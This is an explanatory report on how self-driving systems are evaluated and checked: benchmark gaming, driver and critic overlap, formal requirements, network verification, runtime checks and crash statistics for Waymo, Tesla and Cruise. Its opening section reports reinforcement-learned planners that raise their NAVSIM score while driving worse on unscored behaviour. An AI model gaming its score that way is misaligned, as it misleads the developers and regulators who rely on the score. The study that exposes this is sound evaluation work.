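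*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) documents a subtler case with current driving models. Developers use the NAVSIM score both to compare planners and to train them, but the score gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. The team took paths that followed the route and shifted them sideways into oncoming lanes, keeping the speed and the other scored properties nearly the same. Across 42 pairs, the wrong-way paths covered an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, but the mean score changed by only 0.002 points out of 100.

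Optimised models got worse on this unscored behaviour too. Reinforcement learning raised the smaller ReCogDrive model's score from 86.3 to 90.5, but its compliance with driving direction fell from 98.0 to 96.7 per cent and its planned paths became much less smooth. But NoRD, a model that started with a much lower score, improved its score and its direction compliance.

The team then changed only how the simulator carried out each plan. With tracking, a simulated controller steered the car along the planned path and smoothed out some of the path's irregularities, whereas with playback the car followed the plan exactly. The policies replanned every half second. The table gives their average scores out of 100 before and after reinforcement learning.

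| Planner | With tracking | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller model | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |

For Qwen-Drive, reinforcement learning reduced road departures from 66 to 27 with tracking but increased them from 26 to 111 with playback, in the same 288 scenes. Repeatedly postponed braking may explain the increase. In an earlier set of playback runs, about 83 per cent of the trained model's plans predicted that the car would slow down, but in 196 scenes every new plan raised the speed that the previous plan had set for the same moment.

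A real car uses a controller to follow its plan, so tracking is probably closer to road driving. But the car's controller will differ from the benchmark's. Zhu and colleagues didn't isolate which smoothed-out movements caused the reversal, so the result doesn't show how these models would behave with another controller.

### "Grading its own homework"

Waymo argues that without a robust critic, its driver risks "grading its own homework". But the driver and critic come from the same base model. If that model tends to overlook a school bus's stop arm when seen edge-on, the driver may go past the bus and the critic may not flag the error.

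The amount of protection depends on how often the critic misses the driver's own errors:

unflagged errors per scene = (driver's errors per scene) × (share of those errors the critic misses)

Suppose the driver makes a serious error in 1 of 10,000 scenes. If the critic misses 1 in 100 errors, and its misses are independent of the driver's errors, one error in a million scenes goes undetected. If shared weaknesses make the critic miss half of the driver's errors, one in 20,000 scenes has an undetected error, 50 times as many. Both critics could still miss only 1 per cent of errors when tested on bad driving by people or other software.

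Training against a critic can create this overlap even when the two models start out independent. In another invented example, an early driver makes 1,000 errors in a million scenes, and the critic misses 10 of them. Training then eliminates 99 per cent of the errors the critic caught, leaving about 10, but none of those it missed. The driver now makes about 20 errors, a fiftieth as many as before, but the critic misses half of them. In practice, the critic may miss a smaller share, since fixing one error often fixes similar ones, or a larger share if the policy exploits the critic's mistakes.

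There are still good reasons for the driver and critic to share a base model. When Gao and colleagues trained only RAD-2's scoring network, the collision rate was 33.7 per cent if that network started from the planner's weights and 42.6 per cent if it started from random ones. A critic built separately might interpret scenes less accurately. But even if it independently missed 1 in 10 errors, it would let errors through in only 1 in 100,000 scenes, a fifth as many as the critic that shares half of the driver's errors. Using both critics would reduce this to 1 in 200,000 if their misses were unrelated.

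A critic reviewing a log can also have information that the driver lacked, since the recording may show the stop arm clearly two seconds later. The critic has more time to compute than a driver in traffic, too. Waymo doesn't say how much its critic uses later frames.

### Outside evidence

Waymo's models produce structured descriptions of the scene, such as objects, their attributes and a map of the road, as well as internal numbers that only another network can use. Waymo says the structured descriptions provide verifiable feedback for the critic and for reinforcement learning. For example, a simple rule can compare the description with the car's movement. If the description includes a school bus's extended stop arm and the car drives past it, the rule catches the error even if the critic's network misses it. The rule can't catch the error if the description omits the arm.

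Physical measurements don't depend on the description in this way. An accelerometer records hard braking or an impact even if perception missed the object, but it records nothing unusual when the car smoothly passes a school bus with its stop arm out. Waymo's separate onboard layer for checking planned paths could stop the car if it detects the arm when the main driving system does not.

A car's behaviour could also be compared with a model of human driving. Waymo (2026) has released research code for a reference model of how a competent person responds to a conflict on the road. Researchers can use such a model to test collision avoidance, but not to judge whether a car should have waited when no collision was likely.

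People can correct a critic, provided they see the scenes in which it fails. If they review only what it flags, they won't see the errors it missed. *DriveCritic* (2025) fine-tunes a vision-language model on human comparisons of ambiguous scenes where existing scores often fail, and reports closer agreement with expert preferences than earlier methods achieved. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a faulty written reward and trains a policy on it. People compare that policy's behaviour with a reference policy's, and the method changes the reward only where it was wrongly high. This directs human attention to the reward errors that the policy has learned to exploit.

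Complaints from riders and other road users can reveal some of those errors, but only after the event, and only if someone notices what the car did and reports it.

### Measuring the shared errors

To measure the overlap, developers need a set of the driver's errors that they found without the critic. Suppose complaints and human audits identify 40 genuine errors, and the critic had flagged 22 of them. The critic therefore missed 45 per cent of them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 29 to 62 per cent. Complaints overrepresent errors that bystanders can see, so developers also need to audit a random sample of unflagged driving.

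An audit could be practical if the overlap is large. Suppose people review 60,000 random unflagged scenes and find no serious errors. If 1 in 20,000 such scenes contained an error, they would have only about a 5 per cent chance of finding none. At a minute per scene, the audit would take 1,000 hours. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take 50 times as long. Both calculations assume the reviewers notice every error.

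A controlled test could show whether shared perception is the cause. In simulation, engineers could force the car to pass school buses whose stop arms the driving model had detected, and compare the critic's verdicts with those on scenes where the driving model had overlooked the arm without any intervention. If the critic missed 1 per cent of the violations in the first group and 50 per cent in the second, the two models would probably share a weakness. Engineers could repeat the test with a critic built on a different base model to see whether the gap shrinks. Waymo has not published results from tests like these.

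The critic's overall miss rate would still be weak evidence of how often it misses errors in any one rare situation. If only five of the known errors involved school buses and the critic caught all five, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its miss rate on such errors would extend from 0 to 52 per cent.

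## Writing requirements, proving them and enforcing them while driving

Raters, auditors and critics judge individual pieces of driving, but a test can't fail a car without a stated requirement. Even with a thousand recordings of cars waiting properly for school buses, someone has to turn those examples into a requirement for what a car must do at the next one.

### From a traffic rule to a formula

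Engineers can write requirements in temporal logic, a notation for how conditions change over time. The operator G means "at every moment from now on". The expression p W q means that p stays true until q becomes true, or for ever if q never does. Four conditions are enough for a first attempt at the school-bus rule, and each is either true or false at any moment:

- *bus*: there is a stationary school bus ahead
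- *active*: its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out
- *short*: the car has not reached the bus
- *still*: the car is not moving

The ban on passing then becomes

G[(bus ∧ active ∧ short) → (short W ¬active)]

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and the arrow means "if … then". Whenever the car is short of a bus with active signals, it must stay short of it until the signals end. A program can check this against any log or simulation. If the car draws level with the bus at 8.1 seconds and the stop arm folds in at 9 seconds, the formula is false for that drive.

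A car that creeps towards the bus without reaching it satisfies this formula, but Texas law requires drivers to remain stopped. That takes another one:

G[(bus ∧ active ∧ short ∧ still) → (still W ¬active)]

The Waymo car in Austin, which stopped for a bus and then drove on, broke both.

Writing the rule this precisely exposes problems that are easy to miss in the traffic code's wording. Suppose the signals come on when the car is 15 metres away at 35 miles an hour. With half a second to respond and braking of 8 metres per second squared (m/s²), the car needs about 23 metres to stop, so no policy can obey the rule. The requirement must therefore apply only when the car has room to stop, and if a wet road halves the braking, that room grows to 38 metres. The "remain stopped" formula also forbids a car that stopped in a queue 40 metres back from moving forward with the queue. If engineers define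 *active* frame by frame, the duty to wait ends the first time the lamps go dark between flashes.

People also have to define the terms in a logical requirement. Color doesn't reliably identify a school bus, since a retired one converted into a camper may still be yellow and a minibus full of pupils may not be. The requirement also has to account for a stop arm that jams halfway, a police officer who waves traffic past, and the many American states that exempt drivers on the far side of a divided road. Ratings and comparisons can help developers find gaps. If raters disagree about whether a car should move when the bus driver waves it on, the developer learns that the requirement is incomplete.

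### When requirements conflict

Suppose the car is waiting ten metres short of the bus when an ambulance comes up behind it. The car can let the ambulance through only by pulling three metres forward to the kerb. One way to choose is to rank the rules and compare waiting with pulling forward on the highest-ranked rule on which they differ.

| Rule, highest first | Keep waiting | Pull forward to the kerb |
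|---|---|---|
| Don't hit anyone | Kept | Kept |
| Don't pass a bus with active signals | Kept | Kept |
| Make way for an ambulance | Broken | Kept |
| Remain stopped for the bus | Kept | Broken |

With this order the car pulls forward, but if the last two rules are swapped, it keeps waiting. Both orders are consistent, so logic alone isn't enough to choose between them, and recordings don't help unless some driver happened to face the same conflict. A legislator, a regulator or the developer has to decide. A developer who gives each rule a weight instead still has to choose the weights, and then enough small violations can outweigh a large one.

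Even sensible driving rules can conflict. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. RSS leaves out a rule telling a car to speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind, because that would contradict the duty to brake for the car in front. Each nearby vehicle puts an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the lowest limit. If the limits from three vehicles are 1, −2 and −4 m/s², braking at 4 m/s² satisfies them all. This works because every duty sets only an upper limit on acceleration, which isn't true in the case of the bus and the ambulance.

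*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) rewrites the RSS rules in deontic logic, which deals with obligations and permissions, so that people can derive what the rules imply. It does not cover general traffic law.

### Proving a property of a network

Testing a network means trying inputs one at a time. To verify it formally is to prove a statement about infinitely many inputs at once:

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

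Here f is the network, X is a set of inputs and Y is the set of safe outputs.

A toy network shows how such a proof works. Its inputs are the brightness of a red lamp, x₁, and of the lamp's surroundings, x₂. It has two hidden neurons and produces a braking score, y:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

The property to prove is that y is at least 0.4 whenever x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4.

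The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the range of each value one layer at a time. Here, h₁ is at least 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6 and at most 2 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.2. For h₂, the expression in brackets ranges from 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 to 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.3. The lower bound on y is therefore 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, which is too low to prove the property.

The network is in fact safe, since the true minimum is 0.6. The bound is loose because it combines the smallest h₁, which needs dark lamps and bright surroundings, with the largest h₂, which needs the opposite, and no single input produces both. Splitting the range of x₁ in half gives a tighter bound. For x₁ between 0.5 and 0.6, h₁ is at least 0.6 and h₂ is at most 0.2, so y is at least 0.4. For x₁ between 0.6 and 0.7, h₁ is at least 0.8 and h₂ is at most 0.3, so y is at least 0.5. Both halves pass, which completes the proof.

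This takes a lot of computation for large networks. A neuron like h₂, whose input can be positive or negative within the set, behaves in one of two ways, and 30 such neurons have about a billion combinations. The best verifiers reduce the work by splitting only where they have to and by expressing each bound as a linear function of the inputs. A linear bound loses less information than a fixed range.

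### What current verifiers can handle

Each year researchers compare their verifiers on a common set of tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from July. The main track had 24 groups of tasks, and the following are some of the closest to driving.

| Task group | Network | Property to prove or refute |
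|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | The turn advice obeys written rules |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, images 30 to 64 pixels wide | The predicted sign stays the same after small changes to the pixels |
| Object detection | A cut-down YOLO detector, images 52 pixels wide | At least one box still finds the object after small changes to the pixels |
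| Indoor camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters | The label stays the same when the camera shifts by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre |
| Photographs | 138 million parameters | The label stays the same when one pixel, or up to all of them, change slightly |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found an input that violated it in the other 1,182.

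That success rate applies to tasks that people chose and trimmed to suit verifiers. The entrants voted on which groups of tasks would count, and each task had a time limit. The team that proposed the vision transformers cut them to two or three layers to keep them manageable, and they classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly. The largest network in the table is about the size of the production driving model that Ren and colleagues studied, but the overall total doesn't show how many of that network's 18 tasks any tool solved. The network also takes a single photograph as input, whereas the driving model uses seven cameras and lidar.

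Proofs can be hard for small images too. One of the proposers trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make proofs easier, then gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image. For one network, whose input images are 32 pixels wide, the tool left 14 per cent of cases undecided. That network classified 85 per cent of images correctly, but the tool could certify only 60 per cent as both correct and stable.

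A proof also depends on the verifier being free of bugs. Eight of the 13 competing tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and another tool gave 955, partly because of a last-minute programming error. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, gave none. The organisers eventually want each tool to supply a proof that others can check.

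### Pixels and scenes

Most of the image tasks ask whether a network's answer survives small changes to one picture. Such a set is easy to write down. If the original image has values x⁰₁, x⁰₂ and so on, the set contains every image with

|xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where ε is the largest permitted change. In several of the tasks, ε is one or two steps on a scale of 255.

Nobody can write a comparable formula for "every scene with a school bus", because similar pixels don't guarantee similar meaning. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a stop arm seen edge-on might cover 3 by 20 pixels. Erasing it would change about 0.1 per cent of the image and remove the reason to stop. If the bus instead moved one metre along the road, thousands of pixels would change, but the car would still have to stop. A program that could decide whether any image contains a school bus would define the set, but that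 is the problem the perception network is supposed to solve.

One of the competition's task groups partly solves this problem. A generator network draws a camera image of a car ahead from five numbers, one of which is the distance to the car. Another network then estimates the distance from the image. A verifier treats the two as a single network and checks that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator, for every combination of the five numbers in a small range. A developer could try the same with school buses, but the proof would cover only buses that the generator can draw. It would not cover a stop arm seen edge-on, for example, if the generator had never learned to draw one.

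### Perception contracts

A perception contract splits the problem so that pixels appear in only one half of it. For each true state of the world, such as the car's real distance from a bus, the contract M gives the set of perception outputs that engineers will tolerate. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, set two conditions. In slightly rearranged form, they are:

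Conformance: h(x, e) is in M(x), for every x in R and every e in E

Correctness: f(x, g(y)) is in R, for every x in R and every y in M(x)

Here x is the true state and e stands for conditions such as fog. The perception system h produces a reading, the controller g turns the reading into steering and braking, and f gives the car's next state. R is a set of safe states that a good controller can always keep the car in.

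Suppose the true distance to a school bus is 40 metres, and the contract tolerates readings from 36 to 44. A controller that aims to stop 5 metres short of the measured position will stop at least 1 metre short of the real bus, even if it relies on that one reading. If the contract tolerated readings up to 46, the car could end up a metre past the front of the bus. Engineers can use arithmetic about distances and brakes to prove that the car stops in time when the readings conform to the contract. Whether the readings do conform depends on cameras and weather, and in practice engineers check this on data.

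While driving, the car doesn't know the true state, so Miao and colleagues use the contract to work out which states are consistent with each reading. If readings are always within 4 metres of the truth, a reading of 40 metres means the bus is between 36 and 44 metres away, and the controller acts as if it were 36 metres away. They proved that a car that always acts on the riskiest state consistent with its reading stays safe, as long as the perception system satisfies the contract.

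They tested this in simulation on a car following another along a lane, using every combination of three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 combinations were safe. With real vision software, 45 ended in a crash or a lane departure, all in fog or rain. Their correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened the journeys by an average of 2.8 per cent. In the 12 that remained unsafe, the set of possible states had at some point left out the true one. The team had estimated those sets with a neural network trained on about 5,000 examples. On new data, the sets contained the true state only 91.2 per cent of the time, and the guarantee did not hold for the rest.

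Contracts can still tell developers where a system shouldn't operate. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used them to analyse a vision-guided aircraft landing and a drone flying through gates. The method can find conditions that may make the system unsafe, such as a low sun. A robotaxi company could use a finding like that to narrow its operational design domain. But in Miao and colleagues' method, experts have to list the conditions that matter, so the contract doesn't cover any condition they miss. Showing that perception conforms to the contract around school buses also takes labelled examples of school buses, and 49 correct detections out of 50 leave as much doubt here as in any other test.

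### Checking each plan while driving

Developers can't prove in advance that a large driving network will behave as required, so many check its output while the car is driving. A runtime check is a separate component that tests each planned manoeuvre and can reject it. If it rejects one, the car needs a fallback, such as following another of the planner's paths or braking in its lane.

RSS is one of the best-known sources of rules for such checks. Its five principles are not to hit anyone from behind, not to cut in recklessly, to treat right of way as something others give, to be careful where visibility is limited, and to avoid a crash whenever the car can do so without causing another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned these into formulas. For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

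d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst permitted case, in which the front car brakes at b_max while the rear car accelerates at a throughout its response time and then brakes at only b_min.

Take two cars travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles an hour), a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one. Then

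d = 10 + 0.375 + 21.5²/8 − 20²/16 = 10 + 0.375 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres

or a little over two seconds of driving. If the rear car could count on braking at 8 m/s² as well, 14 metres would be enough.

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car has to start braking within its response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that always does this will never hit the one in front, as long as the front car never reverses or brakes harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed that there are no collisions along the lane, using a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof.

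The proof doesn't cover a front car that brakes harder than the formula assumes. At 10 m/s² it would stop in 20 metres instead of 25. A rear car that had kept exactly the required gap would then be 5 metres too close, and in the worst case would hit the front car at about 14 miles an hour. Setting b_max very high avoids this, but an infinite value treats every car ahead as if it were standing still, which in this example means a gap of 68 metres. Choosing values like this one means deciding how much risk is acceptable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set them, because they determine what drivers may assume about one another.

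The result also depends on accurate measurements. If the perception system measures the front car's speed as 22 metres per second when it is 20, the calculated gap will be 5 metres too short. If the system doesn't detect the front car at all, there is no gap to check.

A runtime check can enforce only the rules it contains. None of the five RSS principles includes a rule about a school bus's stop arm. The following-distance formula doesn't apply to a bus stopped on the far side of the road. The principle about limited visibility might slow the car in case a child steps out from behind the bus, but it wouldn't make the car wait until the bus's signals end. A developer would have to add that rule and the definitions it needs.

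Guan and Li argue that many runtime checks may miss the best moment to intervene because they block immediate dangers without testing whether the car can get back to a situation its driving policy can handle. If a check first intervenes when a car travelling at 35 miles an hour is 15 metres from the bus, no good options are left.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo runs a check of this kind on its robotaxis. In August 2026 Waymo described it as a separate, AI-based system that monitors every path its driving model proposes. It tests the paths against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if one breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo says its techniques include reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so the system is more than a short list of formulas like RSS. An AI-based check may recognise dangers that nobody has written down, but proving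 anything about it is also harder.

Waymo calls the layer independent, but its earlier account suggests that the layer shares at least some of the driving model's information about the road. In December 2025 Waymo wrote that its foundation model produces signals for validating paths, and that the model's structured descriptions of the scene allow safety checks while the car is driving. If the layer detects stop arms only through those outputs, it will miss any arm that the model misses. A wrong remote answer could also cause the layer to miss a violation. In Austin the remote answer was that the bus had no active signals, and a layer that relied on that answer would have allowed the car to drive past.

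Neither post lists the rules, describes what the car does after a rejection, or reports how many dangerous paths the layer has stopped or let through.

### The Cruise crash

A check can also apply a sensible rule in the wrong situation. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her too. According to Fortune (2024), the car stopped, classified the crash as a side impact, and began to pull over with the woman pinned between its wheels. Cruise says the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

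The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise's lawyers and concluded that the car could not have predicted the first collision, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car's sensors registered the other car hitting the pedestrian, but she then fell out of the lidar's view. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* reports Exponent's finding that the car then failed to detect where she was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position.

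According to the recall document on NHTSA's website, the fault was in the collision detection subsystem, which could make a car pull out of traffic after a crash when it should stay put. Pulling over is usually a good rule, because a car stopped in a live lane may cause another crash. If the requirement was to pull over after a side impact, the car met it, based on what its software had detected. The car would have passed tests of that requirement. It would also have passed a following-distance check, because the danger was underneath it, not ahead of it.

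A safer requirement might be

G[collision → (still W clear)]

where *clear* means that the car has positive evidence that nobody is under it or touching it. Failing to detect anyone shouldn't count as evidence when a person was in front of the car a second earlier. Uber's software made a related mistake in Tempe, where it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. The new requirement has a cost, because a car that can't see underneath itself may block a lane after every minor bump until someone comes to look. Developers have to decide which of the two duties ranks higher before the crash, since nobody is on board to decide afterwards.

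Fortune reports that in some early communications with regulators, Cruise disclosed only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had played, or tried to play, a video showing the dragging, but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm found no proof that they had intended to deceive. Cruise stopped its driverless operations on 26 October.

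### The dispute over end-to-end models

How much of this checking is possible depends partly on what can be observed inside the driving network, and Waymo considers pure end-to-end models too opaque. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. He argued that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car on the road can't reload and try again.

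Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that use end-to-end networks, but doesn't quote a reply from any of them. It also notes that the standards Waymo wants everyone to adopt favour a company that has been testing for years. Thirumalai gave no figures for how the rejected systems performed, so outsiders can't tell how far they fell short or whether newer ones would do better.

The two sides may disagree less than the argument suggests. Waymo trains its own foundation model end to end, meaning that corrections from the final output pass back through every part, so it would probably count as end-to-end under the broad definition in Guan and colleagues' survey. A runtime check could use the list of detected objects and the alternative paths from the production model that Ren and colleagues describe, so that model isn't a pure black box. Waymo's objection applies most directly to networks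 that output only steering and braking.

Researchers who work with end-to-end models have their own ways of making them safer. Ren and colleagues retrained the model on takeovers, but that requires people ready to take the wheel, and Waymo's objection concerns cars without them. Guan and Li see neural networks trained on human driving as a key route to highly automated driving, and they want learned corrections like theirs to replace extensive rules for checking a network's output. Like Waymo's validation layer, their method relies on learned components to detect when to intervene.

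Developers could test a validation layer by running the same driving network with and without it on the same scenes, then counting the dangerous plans it stopped, the harmless plans it rejected and the dangerous plans it let through. Running a pure end-to-end network on those scenes too could show whether Waymo's extra structure prevents crashes or mainly makes them easier to explain.

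## What miles driven can show about rare failures

The direct way to measure how often a self-driving car hurts people on the road is to count crashes over the miles its fleet has driven. A developer can't learn this from tests of a runtime check, even if the check passes all of them. For rare events the count is often zero, so engineers need a way to estimate the rate when none have occurred.

If injuries happen at a constant rate of q per mile, the chance of none in n miles is about e^(−nq), the formula that gave the chance of people never seeing a rare situation. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

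e^(−nq) = 0.05, so q = ln 20 / n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

After n miles without an event, the 95 per cent upper bound on the event rate is about three events per n miles. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no events in n miles would be less than one in twenty.

### Tesla's 3.1 million miles

Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) summarises Tesla's own safety report on robotaxi driving with no employee on board from 22 January to 18 October 2026. The totals for six cities add up to 3.11 million miles, over which Tesla counts no injuries, airbag deployments, or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. By the rule of three, the true injury rate could still be as high as one per 1.04 million miles.

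Tesla estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury collisions over the same distance, 4.1 collisions with an airbag deployment, and 0.52 collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist. If those estimates are right, average human drivers would have had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of causing no injuries, and a 59 per cent chance of hitting no pedestrian or cyclist. The lack of injuries is therefore strong evidence that the cars did better than Tesla's benchmark, but the lack of collisions with pedestrians and cyclists is very weak evidence.

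The injury count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla says it left out, for example, a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign and someone went to hospital. If that is the only such case, counting it would move the bound to one injury crash per 660,000 miles. That is still well below Tesla's estimate for human drivers, but outsiders can't easily check how Tesla sorts its crashes. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Tesla was withholding its crash descriptions from the public federal data as confidential business information.

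The count also omits driving with a safety monitor or test driver on board. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) covers the period when safety monitors rode in the cars, and most of that period came before the count began. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* describes eight crashes of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. The four in driverless service happened at about 5 miles an hour or less, and both injury crashes were in tests with a driver at the wheel. Leaving those tests out is reasonable, but the clean record then applies only to a service that stays off motorways and operates at low speeds.

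In December 2026 Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles. If all of them were driverless and injury-free, the bound would improve to one injury per 3.3 million miles. But Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that it wasn't clear whether the figure included supervised driving.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

American roads have recently had roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 250 million, the number of miles a fleet would need to drive without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. Tesla's 3.11 million miles are just over 1 per cent of that.

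In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation with the 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles. They also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its rate accurately, or to show that its rate was lower than that of human drivers.

| What the driving should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
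|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no events occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 per cent lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row comes from the formula

n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ is the car's true rate. The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring the car better to 5 per cent, and the 0.842 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Without the 0.842 the answer is 5 billion miles, but the chance of detecting the improvement is then only 50 per cent. Because the difference between the rates is squared, small improvements are extremely hard to show. A 5 per cent improvement would take 215 billion miles.

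Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles, and concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety". Waymo (2026) said in June that its cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, 11 billion miles would take about 55 years.

Large safety improvements also take far fewer miles to demonstrate than small ones. At the 2013 death rate, human drivers would average 6.3 deaths over 580 million miles, and two or fewer would be statistically significantly below that. Cars with a fifth of the human rate would have an 87 per cent chance of causing two or fewer deaths over that distance, which Waymo's fleet covers in less than three years. But the human rate may also change in that time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

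### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes a much longer record on its online safety hub. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, including 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo then weights it by where its own cars drive, so if they spend more time in dense districts with many crashes, those districts also count for more in the human rate. Waymo compares the number of vehicles in crashes rather than the number of crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts once for each of them. A Waymo crash counts regardless of who was at fault and is categorized by the worst injury to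 anyone involved.

NHTSA estimates that about 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo also raises the human injury-crash rate by almost half. Without this correction, the 82 per cent reduction Waymo reports would be about 74 per cent.

Waymo's published rates and reductions imply the approximate counts below. The intervals follow from those counts if the human rate is exactly right.

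| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85 to 99) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79 to 85) |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% (84 to 97) |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% (74 to 94) |
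| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% (63 to 92) |

These miles are enough to show large reductions in every category listed. The serious-injury count could still rise, because Waymo marks a case as unknown until it has a police report. Results for some narrower categories are still uncertain. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, where human drivers would have had 13, and that difference could be due to chance. The difference is clear for airbag crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the figures were 12 and 241.

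At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet that drove as far as Tesla's would average two, with a 12 per cent chance of none. Even if the two companies counted injuries the same way, Tesla's record of no injury crashes would not show which fleet is safer.

Waymo's researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals. Their study of 56.7 million miles found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives similar figures.

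The hub has no separate category for deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to find a significant difference in deaths, and points to a study that tested its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how accurate the reconstructions are.

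### An independent check, and some objections

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, tested Waymo's claims differently. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of crashes reported to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and counted only those where they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. This excluded scrapes that companies have to report but drivers rarely do. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent interval: 60 to 75 per cent), and its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

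The preprint supports Waymo's main claim but shows how much the benchmark matters. Its figures for San Francisco give a reduction in injury crashes of about 76 per cent, compared with 90 per cent on Waymo's hub. The two figures cover different periods, but some of the gap probably comes from Waymo's adjustments for location and unreported crashes, which Teoh and colleagues didn't make.

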